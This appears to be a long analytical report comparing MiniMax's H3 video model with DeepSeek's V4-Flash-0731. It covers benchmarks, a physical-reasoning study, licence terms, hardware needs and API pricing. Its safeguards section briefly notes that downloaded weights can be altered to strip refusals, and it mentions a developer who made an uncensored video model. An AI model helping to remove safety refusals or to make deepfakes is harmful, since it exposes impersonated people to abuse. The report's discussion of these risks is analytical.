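MiniMax built H3 on the belief that one general model will do better than several specialised ones. Developers had usually used separate models or modes to make video from text, animate photographs, copy movements and edit footage. They also studied speech, sound effects and music separately. MiniMax argues that these divisions limited what creators could do and how well a model could apply what it learned in one task to another.

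H3 learned all of these tasks together from an early stage of its training. MiniMax described each task in ordinary language, with a sentence explaining how the source material relates to the clip H3 should produce, such as "the person from the picture walks the way the dancer does in the video". A conventional system might instead have one button for motion transfer and another for editing. In principle, H3's users can combine instructions in ways that no engineer planned for, just as a language model can answer new kinds of questions.

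Such training needs captions that hardly exist on the internet. Captions for ordinary video training describe what happens in a clip, but MiniMax also needed captions that explain how one clip relates to another, and how sounds match pictures across several shots. It built special models to write them. For most source material, these models condense around 100,000 tokens of analysis to about 4,000. MiniMax says the videos, images and sounds in its reference and editing tasks are all real, which lets it gather more data without constructing pairs artificially.

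Because MiniMax chose to build a general model, it gave up the design of Hailuo 02, its previous video model, which was efficient but would have made a model for many tasks too complicated. Training became harder to organise because inputs now ranged from a single sentence to long videos, and the variance in sequence length tripled. MiniMax ran input understanding and clip generation on separately tuned hardware, which raised training speed by nearly 30 per cent.

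The published model is less unified than this account suggests. MiniMax released two specialised versions of the transformer, one that works from text alone or from a first or last frame, and another that works from reference material. In November it also had a model for still images, H3-Image, which ranked first among open-weight models at generating and editing pictures, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026). MiniMax's launch post doesn't compare H3 with specialised models trained on the same data, which would directly test the company's belief.

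At the launch, MiniMax said H3's understanding of its source material has "significant room to improve" and its visual detail falls short in certain scenes. MiniMax also said the model is too small for some of the abilities the company wants, and that it expects a larger model to benefit more from general training.

### How H3 compares with Seedance and Kling

The best evidence on how good H3's clips look comes from blind votes, in which people choose between two clips made from the same request without knowing which models made them. When MiniMax published the weights on 3 August, H3 ranked first for video editing, second for making video from text and third for animating an image in Artificial Analysis's votes, as reported in The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. It scored 1,130 for editing, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash and two Alibaba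 models, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026).

Results from about August in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* allow a direct comparison with Seedance and with Kling, a model from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou:

| Model | Elo rating | Margin of error | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1,192 | ±7 | 15,202 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,185 | ±9 | 6,555 |
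| Gemini Omni Flash | 1,181 | ±8 | 9,897 |
| MAGI-2 Preview | 1,099 | ±7 | 11,460 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro (1080p) | 1,071 | ±6 | 14,892 |

The top three models are too close to rank. H3's lead of 114 points over Kling 3.0 Pro means voters would prefer H3's clip about 66 per cent of the time. Without sound, H3 came second with 1,346, behind Gemini Omni Flash at 1,365 and just ahead of Seedance 2.0 at 1,337. H3 was also well ahead of MAGI-2 Preview, the next best open-weight model. The table does not include Seedance 2.5. Artificial Analysis lists H3 with the price of MiniMax's own API, so voters probably judged the complete online system, and H3-Base on its own may do worse.

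The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE did include Seedance 2.5 in its 23 October ranking of models for animating images. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) gives H3 71.46 points, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 66.63, Seedance 2.5 64.63 and Kling V3 Pro 64.06. H3's lead came from practical applications, where it scored 75.82 against Wan's 64.75. Wan scored slightly higher in basic abilities, with 68.51 to H3's 67.10.

These scores come from tests rather than votes, and a model scored zero on any task where its restrictions prevented it from making the clip. Seedance 2.5 and the models from Google and PixVerse lost points this way because of limits on showing real people, limits on length, or content moderation. Some of H3's lead of nearly seven points over Seedance 2.5 may therefore come from Seedance's restrictions rather than from better video.

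虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) compared the two models the day after the launch, using the same long prompts and reference files for both. One prompt asked for a fox that runs into a natural history museum at midnight, meets a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton as it comes to life, and touches it with its nose, in one continuous shot with a series of exact camera movements. H3 kept the museum consistent and made it look like a film, but it left out most of the camera movements. Seedance 2.5 carried them out, but the layout of its museum became incoherent.

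For an advertisement, H3 again produced better-looking pictures and Seedance more accurate actions. Both failed at a third task, generating footage of a robot from several cameras at once. The testers did not judge sharpness because they used Seedance through an app that produced only 720p. A handful of clips is too few to show which model is better, but the fox clip and the advertisement both count against MiniMax's claim that H3 excels at following instructions. Voters who compare two short clips may hardly notice a missing camera movement that a director with a storyboard would catch.

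Other testers also found H3 better at atmosphere than at exact structure. 智东西 had it make a 15-second aerial shot of a landscape and found the snowy mountains, light and camera movement natural but a temple obviously artificial. 雷峰网's *给 AI 一张陶罐碎片图，它能还原破裂过程吗？*, a test from 1 September, compared H3 with Seedance 2.0 Fast on physical events such as the breaking of a clay pot. It concluded that H3 was not the strongest at simulating physics, but called H3 a watershed for open-weight video models.

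Rankings of video models go out of date within weeks. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Wan 3.0 entered the top three on Arena, another site that collects blind votes, in the first week of September. By the week of 9 November, IT之家 reported, it was eighth, behind Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh. Kuaishou had opened Kling 4.0 to all users on 15 October, and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had taken first place in two Arena rankings on 5 November. In mid-November, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* compared four leading video models: Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. It did not include H3.

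### Whether H3 can work out what should happen

Votes and most benchmarks test whether a model can produce what the user describes. *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether H3 can work out what the clip should contain. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore, Fudan University and Tencent, put together 517 cases in September. Each prompt states the task but leaves out a key fact, which H3 has to infer from the accompanying images, video or sound.

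The cases cover four kinds of reasoning. In *multi-view spatial reasoning*, H3 has to combine pictures of one scene taken from different angles. Many of the pictures come from cameras on the wrists of a two-armed robot. H3 sees the first and last frames from both cameras and has to generate the two views side by side as the robot does a task, such as putting a measuring cup and a wooden spoon on a tray. In *video-based decision reasoning*, H3 has to continue a video sensibly. For example, if a ball rolls into the road, a child may follow, so the car should stop before any child appears.

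In *audio-based disambiguation*, H3 gets a picture that could lead to several events and a sound that fits only one of them. For example, the picture might show three cups of different materials on a table, and the sound might be one of them hitting the floor. H3 then has to make the right cup fall. In *audiovisual integrated reasoning*, H3 gets a video and a separate sound or spoken instruction. It may have to continue the video in a way that fits the sound, or find and correct something in the video that contradicts what the speaker says.

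The researchers took material from public collections of robot footage, videos and sound recordings, and generated more with other models, including Seedance 2.0. ChatGPT and Qwen3 drafted prompts, and experts edited them to make sure that the text did not give away the answer and that the other inputs contained enough evidence to find it. Three experts then judged each of H3's clips independently and compared their verdicts. They passed or failed each clip solely on whether it met the task's requirement, regardless of how realistic it otherwise looked.

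| Kind of reasoning | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a video | 100 | 56 | 56.00% |
| Combining video and sound | 71 | 34 | 47.89% |
| Combining several views | 200 | 87 | 43.50% |
| Using sound to settle an ambiguous image | 146 | 40 | 27.40% |
| All cases | 517 | 217 | 41.97% |

Results varied widely within each group. H3 succeeded in all nine traffic scenes but in only one of six puzzles. It chose the right event 54.5 per cent of the time for sounds from nature and 17.6 per cent of the time for machinery. In the robot scenes, it completed six of eight threading tasks but a third of the cleaning tasks. Many of these subgroups are so small that one or two clips could change the percentage substantially. The gap between H3's scores for continuing videos and for interpreting sounds is much too large to be chance, but the two groups used different scenes and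 prompts, so it does not prove that H3 handles video better than sound in general.

Zhao and colleagues found several recurring kinds of failure. Sometimes H3 identified a plausible event but assigned it to the wrong subject, as when it confused a cat with a dog. Sometimes the right objects appeared but the expected action did not, as when nobody typed on a visible keyboard. Other clips broke physical rules, such as one in which the parts of a Rubik's Cube moved in impossible ways, or failed to preserve something established in the first part of the video.

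H3's design suggests one possible reason for the poor result with sound. Qwen3-VL, the part of the system that has the most knowledge of objects, never receives the recording, so H3-Base has to match a compressed sound to the right object without its help. H3-Context-IR could make up for this by describing the sound in writing, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether their prompts went through that module, so the explanation is only a guess. A clip can also be wrong because the model identifies the object correctly but fails to draw it.

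The prompts deliberately left out what most users would state, so the overall success rate of 42 per cent does not mean that H3 fails more than half of ordinary requests. Someone who wants the glass cup to fall, for example, can ask for that. The study did not rate how good the clips looked or how well H3 follows a complete description. It also did not run any other model on the same cases, so the results do not show whether H3 is better or worse than Seedance or Kling.

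The study also doesn't report what a model would score by guessing. With three cups on the table, a model that ignored the sound would still pick the right one a third of the time, and would pass those cases if it drew the fall correctly. H3's score of 27.4 per cent therefore doesn't show whether it used many of the recordings, especially as the number of candidates differs from case to case. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing this by keeping the picture the same and changing the sound, which should make a different cup fall if H3 uses the sound.

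## How open the two models are, and what safeguards they carry

Outside developers can fix weaknesses such as H3's trouble with sounds only if they have the weights and permission to change them. Both companies published their weights. DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731 under one of the most permissive licences in software, but MiniMax attached so many conditions to H3 that the education company DeepLearning.AI headlined its article *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*.

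| | V4-Flash-0731 | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| What users can download | The whole model, with the DSpark draft module | H3-Base, in two versions |
| Who may use the weights | Anyone | Anyone outside the US, the EU, the UK and South Korea; people there need a separate licence |
| For what purposes | Any, including commercial ones | Non-commercial use is free; commercial use carries conditions |
| Size of the weights | 167 GB | About 128 GB for one version, or about 44 GB compressed |
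| What the maker keeps | Training data and details of the July training | H3-Context-IR, H3-Regenerate-2K, sparse-attention code, undistilled weights |

### DeepSeek's terms

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell a piece of work, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The work comes with no warranty. Under this licence, a bank could run V4-Flash-0731 on its own servers, train it further on its own documents and charge customers for the result, without paying DeepSeek or asking permission. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, describes it as ready for commercial and non-commercial use, but people who try it through NVIDIA's service must also accept NVIDIA's terms.

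Outsiders can change the model, but the licence does not oblige DeepSeek to disclose its training data, so they cannot rebuild the model from scratch or search the data for a competitor's outputs.

### MiniMax's terms

MiniMax wrote its own licence, the MiniMax H3 Community License. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through it clause by clause as it stood on 5 August 2026. Atlas Cloud sells API access to H3, so it gains customers when using the weights directly looks troublesome, but it gives clause numbers that readers can check.

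The licence grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the United States. It also bars users from displaying "the MiniMax H3 Works or any of their Outputs" outside the permitted territory. A designer in Singapore can legally generate an advertisement with H3, but a client cannot run it in Berlin. Read literally, the clause might also stop the designer from posting the clip on a website that people in Berlin can open. Clips from MiniMax's API can be shown anywhere under the API's separate terms, which set no territorial limit.

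Within the permitted territory, a company needs written authorisation from MiniMax once its commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year. Below that level, commercial use is free, but the company must display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in any commercial product that uses the model. If it offers H3 to others, it must also pass the restrictions on to them, build and regularly review safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report problems, and suspend repeat offenders. Nobody may use H3 or its clips to improve another AI model, which rules out distilling H3 into a competing product.

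Developers own the modified versions they make. MiniMax claims no rights over users' clips and accepts no responsibility for them. If a third party sues over a clip from the downloaded model, the user has to defend MiniMax as well. But MiniMax promises to defend API customers against patent and copyright claims, subject to several conditions and a financial cap. This promise doesn't cover claims over trademarks or a person's likeness.

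Atlas Cloud found an example of the trademark risk among MiniMax's own demonstrations. Someone gave H3 a photograph of a shoe and named a well-known sportswear site as a style reference for a web page. The request did not mention a logo, but the clip shows Nike's logo and the name of a product line clearly enough to read. An agency that used such a clip without checking it could face a claim that neither set of terms covers.

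The commercial terms became harder to interpret at the end of August. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) reports that MiniMax appointed Comfy to sell commercial licences. Comfy develops ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models on one's own computer. According to Comfy's help page *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), last updated on 1 September, anyone who runs H3 locally for business, client work or products needs a commercial licence. The page mentions a $20 million threshold for MiniMax's music model but not for H3.

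MiniMax may have tightened the terms after 5 August, or Comfy may have left out the exemption for smaller companies. Comfy earns money from the licences, so it has a reason to describe the requirement broadly, but it is also MiniMax's official partner. A small studio would have to check the current licence or ask MiniMax before relying on free commercial use.

Comfy offers a monthly Professional licence for up to ten users and an annual Enterprise agreement with no user limit. It publishes no prices for either. Neither plan allows a customer to resell access to H3 through an API or a model marketplace, so a competitor cannot buy a licence and undercut MiniMax's own service. Comfy says the licences are available globally, which gives American and European companies a way to use H3 on their own machines.

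### Why MiniMax excluded four territories

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* gives different reasons for the United States and for the other three territories. In the United States, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are suing MiniMax over Hailuo, its earlier video service. They filed the case in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025. Atlas Cloud reports that on 26 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss it, which sent it into discovery, in which the two sides demand documents and testimony from each other. The decision means that the studios' allegations are strong enough to proceed, but it does not settle whether MiniMax infringed their copyright.

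The EU has begun to enforce its AI Act, but MiniMax says the practical requirements for models that can generate video and people's likenesses are still developing. It sees similar uncertainty in Britain and South Korea. MiniMax says it chose to publish the weights with a territorial limit rather than wait until every country had clear rules. It describes the limit as "not yet" and promises to keep reviewing it and to announce any changes.

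MiniMax continues to sell API access in all four territories because it can apply filters on its own servers, but it cannot control what people do with the weights after downloading them. This explains why the API and the weights have different rules, but not why the licence excludes these particular territories. MiniMax has no more control over a copy of H3 in Brazil or Japan, where the licence permits it, than over one in France. The exclusion therefore appears to protect MiniMax from lawsuits and regulators more than it protects the public from misuse. Even that protection may be incomplete. In the Hugging Face discussion *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, Shinku wondered how an American website could host a model whose licence excludes the United States.

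Developers complained mostly about how MiniMax had advertised the release. MiniMax titled its announcement of the weights "MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source", but programmers normally use "open source" for software that anyone may use for any purpose. One developer, replying to MiniMax's explanation, objected that the company had built excitement around "open weights" and then legally shut out a large part of the community it was addressing. At the launch on 31 July, MiniMax had made the release of the weights subject to laws and regulations, but few readers would have guessed from this that the licence would exclude the United States and the whole EU.

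People in the excluded territories can apply for a licence. MiniMax says it reviews how the applicant plans to use the model and confirms that suitable safeguards are in place, but a MiniMax employee told one developer that applicants would "auto get access". If that is right, MiniMax collects promises without checking them. The application form also required a company name, which left hobbyists unsure what to enter, and MiniMax at first hosted it on Feishu, an outside service, which made some developers suspicious. Another developer asked whether researchers in the excluded territories needed a formal licence just to publish their results. The clause on outputs seems to require one.

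The latest ruling Atlas Cloud reported in the Hollywood case is from May. The company announcements collected in Releasebot's *MiniMax Release Notes* (2026) between 13 August and 11 November include no change to the excluded territories. Comfy's licences have made the exclusion less of an obstacle for companies that can pay. ComfyUI Wiki says anyone can use H3 free of charge for non-commercial purposes, but the licence, as Atlas Cloud quotes it, doesn't give that right to hobbyists in excluded places such as London and Seoul.

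### The parts MiniMax held back

The download doesn't include H3-Context-IR, the module that turns a request into a detailed script, because it relies on several models and services running on MiniMax's servers. MiniMax said H3-Regenerate-2K, which produces the sharper version of a clip, was too complex to publish immediately, and promised to release it when it was ready. Developers can use both through MiniMax's API. MiniMax also promised to publish the code for sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long clips, in a later update.

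This arrangement weakens one of the main arguments for publishing the weights, that a film studio can keep unreleased footage on its own machines. As The Decoder points out, local output stops at 768p. To get 2K with MiniMax's method, the studio has to send its clip and the source material to MiniMax. For regular production, MiniMax recommends putting the clip at a public web address and sending the link. Under the API terms that Atlas Cloud quotes, MiniMax may use customers' inputs and clips to improve its services. A studio with strict confidentiality rules has to accept 768p or use someone else's upscaler.

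The undistilled weights matter most to developers who want to train H3 further. Training the published version on a few hundred clips of a cartoon character may teach it the character but also undo part of MiniMax's distillation and make it follow descriptions less reliably. Hugging Face user muchov raised this problem in *Request for pre-distillation / base H3 weights*, adding that outsiders cannot easily correct it because they don't know exactly how MiniMax did the distillation.

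MiniMax has since made the undistilled weights available, but only to paying customers. Comfy's Enterprise plan includes them, along with new versions of H3 as they appear. MiniMax had not announced the release of the other three parts by 11 November, although it may have uploaded code without announcing it. Users who asked for the 2K module in August in a Hugging Face discussion, *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights*, were told "Still working on it".

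Outside developers filled one of the gaps with their own form of sparse attention, which is used in the FastH3 version that generates a 15-second clip in 10.8 seconds. vLLM reports that a version with full attention takes 14.2 seconds on the same chips.

On 11 November MiniMax released H3-Image, which builds on H3 and generates 4,096 by 4,096 pixel still images in under ten seconds. It accepts up to 16 reference images. MiniMax published its weights too, saying it wanted to let developers customise models and build their own tools. By then it had also published the weights of a music model and promised those of a new language model, M3.1 Flash.

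The restrictions on H3 fit the price-war interpretation better than Hu Qimu's picture of an open ecosystem. MiniMax gives away a version good enough to attract developers, keeps the parts that produce the best results on its servers, and charges companies for the weights that are easiest to adapt. Comfy defends this approach, arguing that training is expensive and that a company like MiniMax needs income to pay for the next open release. Developers have built a good deal on H3 despite the terms. According to ComfyUI Wiki, people had downloaded it through Comfy close to 20 million times by the end of August. A working installation needs at least four files, so if that figure counts files, the number of people is much smaller.

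DeepSeek's terms are closer to what Hu described. Any company in the world can compete with DeepSeek by selling V4-Flash-0731, and several cloud companies host it.

### What it takes to run the models

At full precision, one version of H3-Base needs more memory than any ordinary computer's graphics card has. vLLM lists its four components as 66.3 gigabytes for the transformer, 51.5 for the part of Qwen3-VL that reads text and pictures, about 10 for the video autoencoder and 0.6 for the audio autoencoder. The total is about 128.4 gigabytes, not counting the memory for the clip itself. A server that loads both published versions needs a second transformer but can share the other components, for a total of about 194.7 gigabytes.

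Users can cut about 26 gigabytes from this by leaving out the 13 billion parameters that adjust the transformer to the noise level. They can also store the remaining parameters less precisely. Comfy offers the reduced transformer at one byte per parameter and the Qwen3-VL component at half a byte.

| Component | As published | Without the noise-adjustment parameters | Also compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
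| Transformer | 66.3 GB | about 40 GB | about 20 GB |
| Text and picture encoder | 51.5 GB | 51.5 GB | about 13 GB |
| Video autoencoder | about 10 GB | about 10 GB | about 10 GB |
| Audio autoencoder | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Total | about 128 GB | about 102 GB | about 44 GB |

The last column is calculated from the number of bytes per parameter. Real files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors. Compression rounds the model's numbers, which can change the clips.

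The components also run one after another, so a program can keep most of the model in main memory and move each part to the graphics card when it is needed. vLLM describes a set-up that does this with the transformer's layers, on two consumer graphics cards with 24 or 32 gigabytes each. The set-up keeps the numbers at full precision but needs about 384 gigabytes of main memory. For the 24-gigabyte cards, vLLM suggests starting with a smaller picture.

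With heavier compression, H3 runs on modest machines. Comfy says it works on hardware "as accessible as a 3060", a mid-range gaming card. One user in the *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights* discussion ran it on an 8 GB graphics card with 64 GB of main memory and found it slow but better than any other video model available for home use.

V4-Flash-0731 is harder to fit on a home computer than H3. NVIDIA tested it on H100 chips, which usually have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the 167 gigabytes of weights alone need three chips. The weights are already compressed, so they can't be shrunk as much as H3's, and even the smaller version that DeepLearning.AI mentioned needs a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory.

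Anyone may legally use the MIT-licensed model, but it needs a server or an expensive workstation, so in practice the licence is most useful to companies, cloud providers and universities. H3 has a strict licence but runs on a gaming computer, so its restrictions heavily affect individuals, many of whom have the equipment to run it.

### Safeguards on the servers and in the weights

DeepSeek presented V4-Flash-0731 with scores on nine tests of ability. None of them measures how often the model refuses a dangerous request or how easily a user can talk it out of a refusal. On the security test CyberGym, a higher score also points to greater potential for misuse, since attackers and defenders need the same skill. NVIDIA tells people who deploy the model that they are responsible for adding guardrails and testing it in their own setting.

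MiniMax describes the filters on its hosted service but gives no figures for how well they work. Automated checks examine the text, images and videos that users submit, as well as the detailed scripts that H3-Context-IR writes. They may block material that appears to be unlawful or pornographic, or to infringe someone's rights. MiniMax acknowledges that the checks sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Its description does not mention checks on finished clips or on audio files, although H3 can copy a voice from a recording. In the licence Q&A, MiniMax also lists protection against misuse involving minors among the safeguards on its API.

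MiniMax's filters may be fairly loose compared with those of Seedance 2.5 and some other models, which lost points in SuperCLUE's October ranking because of their filters. Loose filters would help film-makers with legitimate projects but could harm people whose faces appear in fake videos.

MiniMax's server-side checks do not apply to a person who downloads H3-Base, writes the script and generates the clip at home. Anyone with a model's weights can also alter it to stop it refusing harmful requests. In the discussion below MiniMax's Q&A, a developer who had already made an uncensored version of another video model asked whether the licence would allow them to do the same with H3 and then launch a public website with filters for illegal content.

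MiniMax relies on the duties in its licence to prevent abuse of the downloaded model. A company with customers and a reputation to protect will probably build the safeguards that the licence requires, but a person who wants to make a fake video of a neighbour will ignore it, as one critic in the same discussion pointed out. The critic argued that only companies will obey the rules and that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the model. Users must request access on Hugging Face before downloading the official files, but that step cannot control what they do afterwards.

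The security tests discussed earlier, by Britain's AI Security Institute and by DeepSeek, suggest that V4-Pro Preview and V4-Flash-0731 would have been of limited use in a difficult attack. An attacker would have had better tools to choose from, though many of them run on servers where the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts. The tests measured ability rather than how readily DeepSeek's models help with harmful requests, so we can learn little from them about how much protection disappears when someone alters the weights.

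H3 may be the more immediate concern, although it poses no risk to computer networks. A cyber-attack fails if the model makes a mistake at a critical step, but a fake video only has to convince its viewers. Voters already rated H3 level with the best video models of the summer. Film studios need to fine-tune the model on footage of an actor to keep that actor consistent from shot to shot, but the same process can help someone impersonate a real person.

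Open weights also have safety advantages. Zhu and colleagues and Tao and colleagues could not have run their experiments on V4-Flash's memory through an ordinary API. Outside researchers can test a downloaded model without the maker's permission and be sure that it has not changed between experiments. Hospitals and banks that run a model themselves can also keep using it if its supplier withdraws it.

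How these benefits compare with the risks depends on what a model can do and who can run it. The case for publishing V4-Flash-0731 is fairly strong. It was useful for a wide range of work, its known ability to carry out attacks was limited, and it is too large for most home computers. The balance is less favourable for H3, because it runs on cheap hardware and people need little skill to do harm with it. MiniMax's terms also remove some of the benefits of openness by restricting researchers who want to publish clips and studios that want the full 2K system in-house, while doing little to hinder people who ignore licences.

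Neither company can reverse its decision. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw in V4-Flash-0731, DeepSeek can publish a corrected version but cannot make owners of existing copies install it.

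## What the models cost to use, and whether the low prices can last

Customers without the hardware to run V4-Flash-0731 or H3 pay someone else to run it. At launch, DeepSeek's prices per million tokens were $0.14 for new input, $0.0028 for cached (repeated) input and $0.28 for output. MiniMax charged 0.8 yuan per second of 2K video.

MiniMax said H3 cost less than a third as much as mainstream models, which would put their prices above 2.4 yuan per second. 陈 reports the comparison without naming the other models or giving their prices, so it rests on MiniMax's word. The size of the saving also depends a good deal on which model H3 is compared with. If the original Seedance 2.0 cost 2.4 yuan per second, the reduced version released in June would cost about 1.2, and H3 would be only a third cheaper than that.

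### What an agent task and a video clip cost

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent's harness has to send the whole history of the task every time. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and each one adds 10,000 tokens of new files and error messages. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 20,000 and the last 200,000. That makes 2.1 million tokens of input, of which only 200,000 are new. With round figures of 2 million input tokens, 90 per cent of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens, the task cost this much at launch:

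- Cached input: 1.8 million tokens at $0.0028 per million = $0.005
- Fresh input: 0.2 million tokens at $0.14 per million = $0.028
- Output: 0.05 million tokens at $0.28 per million = $0.014
- Total: about $0.047

If DeepSeek had charged the fresh rate for all the input, the task would have cost $0.294, more than six times as much.

Cached tokens make up most of the input here but only 11 per cent of the bill. Their share of the bill rises in longer tasks, because the amount of repeated text grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. A task with 100 such calls would send about 50 million input tokens, 98 per cent of them repeated, and cached input would make up about 40 per cent of the cost. In its September announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek wrote that charges for cached input "often account for a large share of agent costs".

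A 15-second 2K clip from H3 cost 12 yuan, or about $1.80, as much as 38 of the shorter agent tasks.

### Price per token and price per finished task

Customers want finished work, and a cheap model can be expensive if it writes at great length or often fails. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is:

cost per success = c / p

The average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, provided that the attempts are independent and the customer can recognise a success. At the 67 per cent success rate Vals AI measured on Terminal Bench 2.1, attempts priced at $0.047 cost $0.07 per success. At the 7 per cent DeepSeek reported on Terminal Bench 4.0, each success would cost $0.67, and someone would have to check about 14 attempts to find it. Similarly, a director who keeps one H3 clip in four pays 48 yuan for each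 clip used in the film.

Per-token prices can exaggerate the gap between models. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. That is 179 times V4-Flash-0731's launch price, but Fable 5 is also a much stronger model. The gap was far smaller between V4-Flash-0731 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that, at maximum reasoning, V4-Flash-0731 cost $0.03 per task in the index and Luna cost $0.05. OpenAI had just cut its prices.

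### Two explanations for the low prices

The first explanation is that engineering has made the models less expensive to run. DeepSeek compresses its cache and MiniMax compresses video into fewer tokens, so each request needs less memory and computation. MiniMax also told 陈 that it balances short and long jobs to keep its chips busy. If this explains the prices, both companies should charge clearly more for a request than it costs to serve, and outsiders should be able to run the same weights at similar prices.

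The second is that the companies accept thin margins or losses to win customers, and investors make up the difference. *智谱、MiniMax狂飙，等待解禁的180天*, published on TMTPost's Chinese site (钛媒体) three weeks before H3 came out, argued that MiniMax had little choice. The company had tried to raise prices once, but customers resisted and it had to lower them again.

DeepSeek's open licence allows other companies to host V4-Flash-0731 and sell access to it. Doubleword, a hosting company, charges $0.09 per million fresh input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, about 36 per cent less than DeepSeek's launch prices. Doubleword did not have to pay to develop the model, only for the computing power to run it. Unless Doubleword is selling at a loss, DeepSeek's launch prices for fresh input and output were not below the cost of running the model.

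Doubleword's price for cached input, however, is $0.02 per million tokens, seven times DeepSeek's launch price, so the example task costs $0.063 there, a third more than it did at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's advantage may therefore be that it can store and reload text it has already processed more cheaply. The comparison is rough, because Doubleword mainly processes work in batches and has limited capacity for immediate answers.

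### DeepSeek's price changes

V4-Flash-0731's launch prices lasted 16 days. DeepSeek had said in June that it would introduce peak-time pricing with the official V4. It announced the new rates on 13 August, and they took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August. It lowered them on 10 September, when V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash-0731. The August prices below come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and the September ones from DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The last row shows what the example task costs at these prices.

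| Price per million tokens | 31 July | 16 August, off-peak | 16 August, peak | 10 September, off-peak | 10 September, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.014 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| Fresh input | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Example task | $0.047 | $0.090 | $0.179 | $0.065 | $0.131 |

Rai reported an increase of "more than four times", which is right for output at peak hours. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, Monday to Friday, or about a fifth of the week. They fall in the evening and at night in New York, so an American office paid off-peak rates all day, and its cost for the example task roughly doubled.

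The increase probably eliminated V4-Flash-0731's price advantage over Luna. Every off-peak rate rose by at least 57 per cent, so the index task that cost $0.03 would cost about $0.05 or more off-peak and at least $0.09 at peak hours.

DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", plausibly because it is short of computing power. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that DeepSeek uses more than 70 per cent of its computing power to train new models and less than 30 per cent to serve customers. That gives it good reason to ration capacity at busy hours even if every request is profitable. 张 also reports that Liang Wenfeng told investors the smaller models run smoothly on gaming graphics chips, which could ease the shortage without taking advanced chips away from training.

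In September DeepSeek said V4.1-Flash was cheaper to run and that the company was "passing the savings on", according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the price cut at up to 32 per cent. That figure fits the cut for fresh input, but the price of cached input fell by 57 per cent and the price of output by only 9 per cent.

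These differences closely follow the new model's design. V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters for each input token, down from 13 billion in V4-Flash, and its cache needs a quarter of the fast memory. It activates 16 billion parameters for each output token, more than before, and DeepSeek cut the output price least. In dollars, both input rates returned close to their July level, while output still cost more than twice as much as in July. Cached input went back to exactly 0.02 yuan per million tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

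Competition could also have produced this pattern. Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent had all released cheap, fast models in the weeks before. TMTPost found that prices for ordinary input and output in this part of the market had nearly converged, but prices for cached input still differed, so a large cut in cached-input prices was the best way to undercut competitors.

DeepSeek had also planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. According to its change log, it kept V4-Pro available "in response to user demand" and did not change how it bills for the model. The October update to V4.1-Flash left prices the same.

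### DeepSeek's finances

DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from people who spoke to The Information. The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* repeats The Information's figures. MiniMax is listed in Hong Kong and has to report its results. Its figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which is unaudited, though Ernst & Young reviewed it.

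| | DeepSeek, January to July 2026 | MiniMax, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 million yuan (about $71 million) | $116.6 million |
| Gross margin | 44.6% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin on API sales | 82.9% | not given |
| Net loss | about 715 million yuan ($106 million) | $358.0 million |

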